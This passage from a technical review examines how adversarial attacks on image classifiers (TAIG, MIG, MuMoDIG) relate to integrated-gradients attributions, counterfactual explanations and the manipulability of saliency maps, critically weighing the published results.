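Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits from MNIST. It produced the requested wrong answer in 97.10% of cases and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784.

### Replacing the gradient with integrated gradients

Later work focused on transfer, which means using adversarial examples made on one network, the surrogate, to fool others. An attack that follows the surrogate's gradient too closely may exploit quirks that the other networks don't share. Liu and colleagues suggested that techniques that reduce noise in saliency maps could also improve attacks, for instance by moving the input against a SmoothGrad map.

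Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack Based on Integrated Gradients*, did this with IG. Their attack, TAIG, replaces the gradient in the signed step with an IG map of the correct class's logit, computed from a black image:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{IG}(x))$$

This can help where the gradient vanishes. In the earlier example, a gradient attack stalls at $x = 2$ because the function is flat there. IG with a baseline of zero is still positive at that point, so TAIG lowers $x$ and eventually leaves the flat region.

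A second version, TAIG-R, computes IG along a random path of short straight segments. It places points at equal intervals between the black image and the input, adds random noise to each, and sums the IG maps of the segments between them.

Huang and Kong argue that in a ReLU network the signs of the IG map approximate the signs of the gradient. Their proof assumes that second derivatives are zero, which is true inside each linear region but not at the kinks between regions. If the proof held for the whole path, the signs would agree at every pixel that isn't black. They agreed at 68% of pixels on the straight path and 58% on the random path, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

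The sign function also discards most of what makes IG an attribution, because the step doesn't depend on the relative sizes of the attributions or on whether they sum to the right total. With a black baseline, the distance that multiplies each pixel's average slope is never negative, so it can't change the sign. Huang and Kong point out that the straight-path version therefore uses the sum of the gradients at dimmed copies of the image. A more accurate integral doesn't help either, since raising the number of sample points from 20 to 70 left the average success rate between 33% and 34%.

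The main comparison used 5,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet50 surrogate and five other networks. With 600 gradients per image and an l-infinity limit of 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the straight-path version succeeded in 31.7% of cases and the random-path version in 52.8%. An attack very similar to the straight-path version, averaging gradients over copies of the image with rescaled pixel values, reached 27.8%. LinBP, which uses no attribution and skips some nonlinear steps when it computes the gradient, reached 46.5%.

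*Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, by Ma, Li and colleagues, introduces Momentum Integrated Gradients (MIG), an attack that AttEXplore+ later turned back into an attribution method. MIG replaces the gradient in the momentum formula given earlier with an IG map, and the sign of the result determines the next step. When the surrogate was the transformer DeiT-S, MIG fooled eight other networks in 85.0% of cases on average, compared with 64.5% for an earlier momentum attack that uses plain gradients.

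An ablation on 1,000 images tested what IG contributes. With DeiT-S as the surrogate and ViT-L as the target, replacing the gradient with IG in the momentum attack raised the success rate from 61.5% to 86.3%. In a single step without momentum, the same replacement lowered it from 40.2% to 19.9%, and the other three surrogates showed the same pattern. IG therefore gave a worse first direction than the plain gradient and helped only over many steps. MIG also averages 20 gradients per step, so some of the gain may come from the averaging.

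### Do the maps agree across models?

The usual explanation for the better transfer is that IG maps from different models resemble each other more than plain gradients do. Huang and Kong support this with pictures of IG maps from several networks, as do Ma and colleagues. However, Ma and colleagues smoothed their pictured maps by averaging over five noisy copies of the image, which could itself make the maps look more alike.

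IG maps from different models can also look alike because each map multiplies the model's average slopes by the same image. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 10 and 1, and the average slopes along the path from black are $(1, -2)$ in one model and $(1.5, 1)$ in another. The IG maps are $(10, -2)$ and $(15, 1)$, which are only 15 degrees apart, although the average slopes are 97 degrees apart. The signs disagree at the second pixel, so the two attacks would move it in opposite directions. A direct test of this explanation could compare the signs of the maps across models, over many images, with the signs of the plain gradients.

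Ma and colleagues also credit implementation invariance, but this can't explain an advantage over the gradient, which has the same property. Two networks that agree on every input also have the same gradients wherever the gradients exist. Implementation invariance also applies only to such networks, while attacks transfer between networks that disagree on some inputs. Ma and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call the argument qualitative.

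### Monotone and varied paths

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, found that a poor choice of baseline can ruin an attack based on integrated gradients (IG). Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.3, the baseline is 0.8 and the score rises with the pixel's value at a slope of 2. IG correctly gives the pixel an attribution of −1, because the score is lower at 0.3 than at the brighter baseline. But because the attribution is negative, the attack brightens the pixel, which raises the score it was supposed to lower.

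The proposed remedy, MuMoDIG, requires monotone paths, on which no pixel gets darker between the baseline and the input. To make the baseline, it sorts the pixel values in each colour channel, splits the sorted list into groups at random and replaces each value with its group's minimum. For example, the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, split in the middle, become 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. It also varies the paths by resizing, padding or slightly distorting the image, then averages the resulting maps and adds momentum as MIG does.

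The table shows average success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-18 surrogate, across seven other networks and five defences. SIA transforms parts of the image at random and uses no attribution.

| Attack | Altered images per step | Success |
|---|---|---|
| MIG (black baseline) | 6 | 50.8% |
| Six arbitrary baselines | 36 | 13.6% |
| One monotone path | 6 | 53.0% |
| Six monotone paths | 36 | 56.4% |
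| SIA | 6 | 67.2% |
| MuMoDIG | 6 | 73.9% |

Monotone baselines recovered the performance lost with arbitrary ones, but most of the improvement over MIG came after Ren and colleagues added the transformed copies. MuMoDIG had the best average on five of the six surrogates. On the sixth, Swin-T, the attack GRA averaged 74.5% and MuMoDIG 73.0%.

For a fixed number of altered images, using them for more transformations worked better than using them for more points along one path. MuMoDIG therefore takes only one point on each path by default. A single point doesn't approximate the integral closely, and on a monotone path the product of gradient and distance has the same sign as the gradient or is zero. The attack thus essentially uses a weighted average of gradients from altered images.

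A monotone path is also not strictly necessary for good transfer. By Huang and Kong's formula, about a quarter of the segments on TAIG-R's path move a mid-grey pixel backwards when there are 30 segments and the limit is 0.03. TAIG-R still did much better than the straight-path version, so the noise seems to have helped more than the backward segments hurt.

Ren and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They write that an explanation depends mainly on the magnitude of the product of slope and distance, whereas an attack depends more on the sign.

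### Attributing the effect of an attack

An attribution can also explain the attack itself. In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (a different group from the one that proposed boundary attributions) divide the size of the perturbation an attack needs among the regions of an image. They split the image into an 8 by 8 grid and run attacks that may change only some of the regions. A region is important if the attack needs a much larger perturbation when it can't change that region.

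The researchers combine the results using the Shapley value, which averages a region's effect over the orders in which regions can become available. They add a border around the image so that an attack has some pixels to change even when all regions are off limits. Suppose an attack needs a perturbation of size 10 if it can change only the border, 6 if it can change only region B, 4 if it can change only region A, and 3 if it can change both regions. Making region A available reduces the required size by 6 if A comes first and by 3 if it comes second, an average of 4.5. For region B, the reductions are 4 and 1, an average of 2.5. These averages add up to the total reduction of 7.

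They compared l2 attacks with l-infinity attacks on three networks and four datasets. The l-infinity perturbations were spread over the whole image, but the important regions were more concentrated. In a photograph of a girl, for example, they were mainly on her face. The average overlap between the two attacks' importance maps ranged from 0.68 to 0.76, while the average overlap between their perturbation sizes ranged from 0.47 to 0.67. This agrees with the earlier point that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. But each average covers only ten images, and two unrelated maps would have an expected overlap of 0.5 if their values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and can overlap more if the values cluster.

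Wang and colleagues also measured how perturbed pixels work together. They kept a finished perturbation, switched parts of it on and off, and shared out the change in the target's logit minus the true class's logit. The interaction of a group $S$ is

$$I(S) = \phi_S - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

where $\phi_S$ is the group's Shapley value when it counts as a single player and $\phi_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ on its own account. They interpret a positive number as cooperation and a negative one as conflict.

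The published formula doesn't always support this interpretation. If two pixels change the score by 1 together but have no effect alone, and no other pixel matters, each has a Shapley value of $1/2$. The pair treated as one player has a value of 1, so the interaction is zero, even though neither pixel has any effect without the other. If the change requires three pixels, the interaction of any two is $1/2 - 2/3 = -1/6$, which would count as conflict.

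The researchers grouped neighbouring pixels with strong interactions into components, but these did not match visual concepts. One component covered part of a girl's neck and hair along with areas that had no obvious meaning. On networks with standard training, 56% to 69% of the components lay mainly on the object, compared with 79% to 90% after adversarial training. This fits the cleaner attribution maps of adversarially trained networks, although the weakness in the interaction formula makes the components hard to interpret.

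### Sensitivity is not the same as a reason

Ma and colleagues conclude that their results suggest "an intrinsic connection between model interpretability and model robustness against attacks". The transfer results support a limited version of this. If a direction computed from one network's attributions changes the answers of other networks, the direction contains information about what those networks are sensitive to, and the first network must share some of that sensitivity.

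The results provide much less evidence about whether the highest-ranked features were the reasons for the original decision. In a single signed step, the attributions $(100, 1)$ and $(1, 100)$ produce the same attack, although they rank the features in opposite orders, so we can't tell from a high success rate which ranking is right. Even the signs can be misleading. In the example with the brighter baseline, a correct attribution led to a step that worked against the attack.

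Attribution maps of the attacked images don't fill this gap. Ma et al. and Ren et al. show that after their attacks, these maps highlight the background instead of the object, and they take this as a sign that the attack disrupted the model's attention. But an attack that steps against the IG map is likely to change that map, so the change is weak evidence that the original map identified the model's reasons.

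The attack of Papernot and colleagues does use the ranking, so its success is better evidence that the top-ranked pixels matter, but they matter for reaching another class. When the attack brightens pixels to turn one digit into another, it can't brighten those that are already white, so many of the pixels it changes may lie outside the strokes that led the network to its original answer.

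## Arguments for and against treating the two as one procedure

Papers that link attacks to attributions, or claim to unify them, may be making any of three claims:

- The two procedures share a computation. Liu and colleagues defend this, and their result for cross-entropy gradients supports it.
- Every attack path defines some attribution. Pan and colleagues build AGI on this idea, and Zhu and colleagues extend it to any attack in ABE. The line-integral identity proves it, although the resulting attribution lacks linearity.
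- An attack and an attribution answer the same question. In the paper on AttEXplore+, Zhu and colleagues argue that if the baseline always changes the model's output, attribution amounts to finding the features that change its decision.

The first two claims barely support the third. The line-integral identity also holds for a random walk, so it can't show that an attack path is especially relevant to the decision. The hitting-set duality comes closer to proving the third claim, but it concerns sets of features rather than numerical shares.

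Goldwasser and Hooker use "unifying" differently, to mean pairing a counterfactual image with a list of attribute scores. They attack a latent code rather than pixels because a pixel attack can change the prediction without substantively changing the picture.

### The case for one question

In an invented example, a network classifies a photograph as a sheep, and noise too faint to see changes its answer to "dog". An attribution along the attack path assigns 30% of the drop in score to the sheep and 70% to the grass and sky. Someone who accepts the third claim would say that this attribution explains the original answer, and could give three reasons.

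A classifier chooses among alternatives, so an explanation of why it chose "sheep" must also say what it chose "sheep" over. The attack supplies that alternative, whereas integrated gradients from a black image compares the photograph with an input that nobody would confuse with it.

The model also determines where its answer changes, whereas a person has to choose a black or grey baseline. Zhu and colleagues claim that using an adversarial example as the baseline removes the ambiguity in choosing one. This is only partly true, because the nearest point where the answer changes depends on how we measure distance, and an attack may not find it.

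Finally, an attack path stays close to the input. If each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8, every image on the path looks like the original photograph. Halfway along IG's path from black, the photograph has half its brightness, and the model's behaviour there may have little to do with the decision. But *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews theories that place adversarial examples in regions with few or no real images, even though real images are nearby. An attack path may therefore also leave the region where real images are common, through changes that people can't see.

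### The cheapest change and the evidence used

The main objection is that an attack searches for an easy way to change the answer, which may have little to do with the evidence behind that answer. Take the score $x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input $(4, 0.2)$. IG with a zero baseline attributes 4 to $x_1$ and 0.6 to $x_2$, so $x_1$ supplies 87% of the score. A signed attack attributes only 25% of the drop in score to $x_1$, because the score is three times as sensitive to $x_2$. Both results are correct, but IG shows where the present score came from, while the attack shows where a small change would lower it most.

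Zhu and colleagues similarly object that AGI may focus too much on sensitivity to small perturbations and neglect important features of normal inputs. The same objection applies to AttEXplore, which also moves the input by small signed steps. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a related concern when they warn about adversarial baselines.

Suppose the noise added to the sheep photograph lowers the sheep logit from 8 to 7 and raises the dog logit from 3 to 7.2. The gap between them changes by 5.2, and 4.2 of that comes from the dog logit. So about 80% of the change is new evidence for a dog, and 20% is lost evidence for a sheep. An attribution of the sheep's probability mixes the two, but a program can separate them by adding up the gradient of each logit along the same path.

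A supporter could reply that the absence of evidence for "dog" is partly why the network answered "sheep". This is reasonable if the user asked why the answer was not "dog". But the absence of evidence for every other class was also part of the reason, and an untargeted attack ends at "dog" only because that class was easy to reach. The reply works best for a targeted attack, where the user has chosen the comparison.

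### Features that predict well but that people can't see

The grass and sky in the sheep map look like noise, but the map may still be right. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary images contain patterns that help to predict the label but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them.

In their definitions, a feature is any function $f$ of the input, such as one that measures how furry an animal looks, rather than a single pixel. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

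$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma \ge 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The weak features in the earlier adversarial training example are non-robust. Each equals $0.1y$, so its average product with the label is 0.1, but an attack of size 0.2 lowers the average to −0.1.

To show that real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong:

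1. Take a training image and choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that assigns one target to each original class.
2. Run a targeted attack on an ordinary network, so that a small change makes it answer with the target class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
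|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random targets, a little of the network's accuracy could come from visible features, because an attack can slightly alter those too. The fixed rule prevents this. If every altered sheep has the label "dog", a network that learns the visible shape of a sheep will classify real sheep as dogs and do badly on the test. Good accuracy therefore has to come from the faint changes.

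Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people. On this view, the grass and sky may belong in the sheep map, and a cleaner map would hide part of what the network uses. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also treats these features as useful predictors, which people may miss because the patterns are too fine or too spread out. It adds that people who had to choose which label a computer would give an adversarial image did well above chance on most of the images. Some of these features may therefore be recognisable to people.

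This is a good reply to the claim that a strange map must be wrong, but it doesn't show that the sheep map is right. The experiment shows that a perturbation towards "dog" contains real evidence for dogs. It doesn't measure how much the network relied on faint features when it answered "sheep". Not all attacks use such features, either. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a network can't learn a good classifier.

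A pixel map may also fail to show the feature. A signed attack of length 1 gives both pixels an attribution of 1 whether the score is $x_1 + x_2$, which measures overall brightness, or $x_1 - x_2$, which measures contrast. And if the network does rely on faint patterns, a faithful map from IG should include them too, so the argument supports noisy maps in general rather than attack paths specifically.

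### Many attacks, many maps

Several different attacks can succeed on the same image. When Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary in one perpendicular direction after another, the changes became noticeable only after about 50 directions in the ordinarily trained network and about 20 in the adversarially trained one.

This would not happen if the boundary were a single flat surface. The shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so any direction at right angles to that route runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. The boundary must therefore curve around the image or consist of several pieces. Dozens of invisible changes could each serve as the endpoint of an attribution, and the only basis in the model for choosing one as the explanation is that it is slightly smaller than the others.

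The usual reply is that IG has the same problem, because its map depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey go further and say that no feature attribution is free of assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

The reply that every attribution depends on a choice is correct, but it weakens the case for attack paths. Supporters of adversarial baselines object to the arbitrary choice of baseline in integrated gradients, but an adversarial baseline also depends on arbitrary choices, which are hidden in the attack's settings. It is easier for a reader to judge whether a black image is a sensible comparison than to judge a step size, a random seed and a stopping rule.

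Research on counterfactual explanations suggests that showing the user several explanations is a better response. Goldwasser and Hooker describe DiCE, a method that generates a set of counterfactuals because one outcome can have several valid explanations. For the sheep photograph, this would mean several maps, each labelled with the class the attack reached and the distance it travelled. If the sky has a large share in only one map, we should not call it the reason for the answer.

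### Are adversarial examples counterfactual explanations?

The third claim also depends on whether an adversarial example can explain a decision even without a map. Methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples can solve the same optimisation problem:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda \, d'\left(f(x'), y_{\text{des}}\right)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the new input $x'$ is from the original, $d'$ measures how far the model's output is from the desired answer $y_{\text{des}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

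Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". According to Freiesleben, they also saw that adversarial examples often use unsuitable measures of distance and may describe impossible situations. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent but differ in what their inputs mean. For example, a loan applicant can make sense of "your salary is too low" but not of a list of pixel changes. They conclude that explaining deep networks will require interpreting the hidden layers.

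Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. They also derive upper bounds on the distance between the two kinds of solution and check these bounds on several real datasets. The results concern the methods' final solutions and don't establish whether a person could understand or act on the change.

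Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ by definition. He defines a counterfactual as the closest input that gets a different answer, and an adversarial example as any input within a chosen distance that gets a different, wrong answer. In his example, if a classifier were always right, a picture of a 3 would still have a counterfactual, such as a similar picture of a 9, but it would have no adversarial examples.

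His loan example shows the difference. A bank's model rejects an applicant. It would have accepted her if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one loan fewer, and this counterfactual tells her what to work towards. The model would also accept her if she claimed to own two more pets than she does, which is an adversarial example that exploits the model's mistake.

Researchers often distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial attacks by their aims. Counterfactuals should be realistic, involve few changes and suggest something the person affected can do, while attackers want changes that nobody notices. Freiesleben points out that these aims can overlap. An attacker may prefer a realistic change because it is harder to detect, and someone may use a counterfactual to learn how to deceive the system. He therefore doesn't make realism part of either definition.

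He also explains why the same formula tends to produce misclassified images but sensible advice for tabular data. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images from different classes usually lie far apart. The nearest input that the model classifies differently is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, where the model is unreliable. Tabular data has fewer features, with simpler relationships between them, and researchers often add constraints that keep the result realistic.

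The perfect-classifier argument shows that the two concepts differ, but a single input can still fit both. If the network correctly classified the sheep photograph, the nearest input it classifies as "dog" is a counterfactual by Freiesleben's definition. It is also an adversarial example, because the picture still shows a sheep.

The attribution calculation doesn't use the correct label, so the same calculation can explain how to correct a mistake or how to cause one. For example, Goldwasser and Hooker's attack on a misclassified 6 changed the model's answer from 0 to 6. Because the new answer was correct, the result isn't an adversarial example in Freiesleben's sense. A user needs to know whether the change corrects a mistake or causes one before treating the attribution map as advice.

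### Attacks on the map

An attacker can also change a model's explanation without changing its prediction. According to *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025), *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) introduced such attacks and showed that they can drastically alter gradient-based maps with imperceptible changes to the input.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker can make an attribution map match an arbitrary target picture while keeping all class probabilities almost constant. The paper also derives a limit on how far an attacker can change the map. This limit grows with the distance between the original and altered inputs and with the curvature of the surfaces on which the model's output is constant.

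The score $x_1 + 0.01 \sin(100 x_2)$ shows why curvature matters. At $x_2 = 0$, both slopes are 1. Raising $x_2$ by about 0.016 reduces the slope in $x_2$ to zero, and lowering $x_1$ by 0.01 returns the score to its original value. The saliency map changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$, although the score is the same and the input has barely changed. IG with a zero baseline hardly changes, because the rises and falls cancel along the path and the attribution to $x_2$ never exceeds 0.01.

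However, IG maps can still be manipulated. Pesce and colleagues changed saliency, IG and DeepLIFT SHAP maps on ImageNet in a single step, without access to the model's weights, by blending into each image the most highly attributed pixels of an image from the second most likely class. The maps changed more than they did under random noise, and the predicted class stayed the same.

### A stability test of entropy-regularised IG

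Myana and colleagues designed ERIG to resist such changes, and tested it with their own attacks. These use projected gradient steps to make the new map's direction as different as possible from the original's, with a penalty if the predicted class changes. Each attack takes 100 steps from each of three starting points and may change each input value by up to 0.1. For ReLU networks, they smoothed the kinks in the activation function during the search, then measured the maps on the original network.

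The table compares IG, ERIG and IDGI (the squared-gradient method). Absolute change is the length of the difference between the two maps. Relative change is the percentage change in the map divided by the percentage change in the image. Each figure is the median, across images, of the worst result found for each image.

| Network | Absolute: IG | IDGI | ERIG | Relative: IG | IDGI | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
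| ResNet101 | 2.04 | 0.033 | 0.00013 | 117.3 | 65.5 | 1.0 |
| EfficientNet | 1.27 | 0.025 | 0.00090 | 65.0 | 77.8 | 14.2 |
| MobileNetV4 | 1.76 | 0.009 | 0.00091 | 40.6 | 39.7 | 11.1 |
| ViT-Base | 1.29 | 0.037 | 0.00032 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 4.4 |
| EVA-02 | 1.17 | 0.030 | 0.00023 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 4.1 |
| DeiT3 | 1.39 | 0.033 | 0.00014 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 1.9 |

ERIG was the most stable on every network. Myana and colleagues report an average improvement of about 90 times over the next-best method, but much of this comes from measures that depend on the map's scale. Dividing every attribution by 1,000 would make the absolute change 1,000 times smaller without making the map more stable. When stability is measured by relative change, ERIG's lead ranges from about 4 times on MobileNetV4 to 63 times on ResNet101, and IDGI's large advantage over IG disappears on three of the six networks.

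Spreading credit evenly also reduces a map's Euclidean length. If a total of 1 is divided equally among the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, the map has a length of about 0.003, compared with 1 if a single value receives all the credit. A perfectly even map would be perfectly stable as long as the score stayed the same, but it would give no information about the decision. ERIG gets closer to this extreme when its weights are nearly uniform. Myana and colleagues acknowledge that a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful, and they recommend measuring faithfulness and localisation as well.

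### What the fragility counts against

When similar images get different saliency maps, the model is partly the cause. A saliency map shows the model's gradients, so if the gradients differ between two similar images, an accurate map must differ too. Myana and colleagues trace the problem to training, which usually puts no direct limit on how irregular the gradients can be.

The attribution method matters too. The earlier score $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is 1 at both $(1, 1.01)$ and $(1.01, 1)$. IG from zero and a signed attack both give all the credit to $x_1$ at the first input and to $x_2$ at the second, while the Shapley value gives each feature half at both inputs. The model is the same throughout, so the sudden change in the IG map can't be due to the model alone.

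Whether this sensitivity counts against an explanation depends on its use. Pesce and colleagues imagine a clinician who receives the correct diagnosis with a manipulated map and treats the wrong cause. But an engineer looking for irregular behaviour in the model might want the map to be that sensitive.

Fragile maps don't refute the link between attacks and attributions, because changing an answer exploits steep slopes in the model's score, while changing a map exploits curvature and kinks. A small attack makes the linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s misclassify nearly every digit, but altering the image can't change its saliency map, since the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere.

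A small change to the image can alter an attack-based map both by changing the slopes along the path and by sending the attack to another part of the boundary. Myana and colleagues didn't test any attack-based maps, and their method would need changes to do so. It has to differentiate the map with respect to the image, but the derivative of a signed step is zero almost everywhere, so the calculation would miss most of the ways the path can change. An attack-based map could then appear stable only because the test missed the image changes that would alter it.
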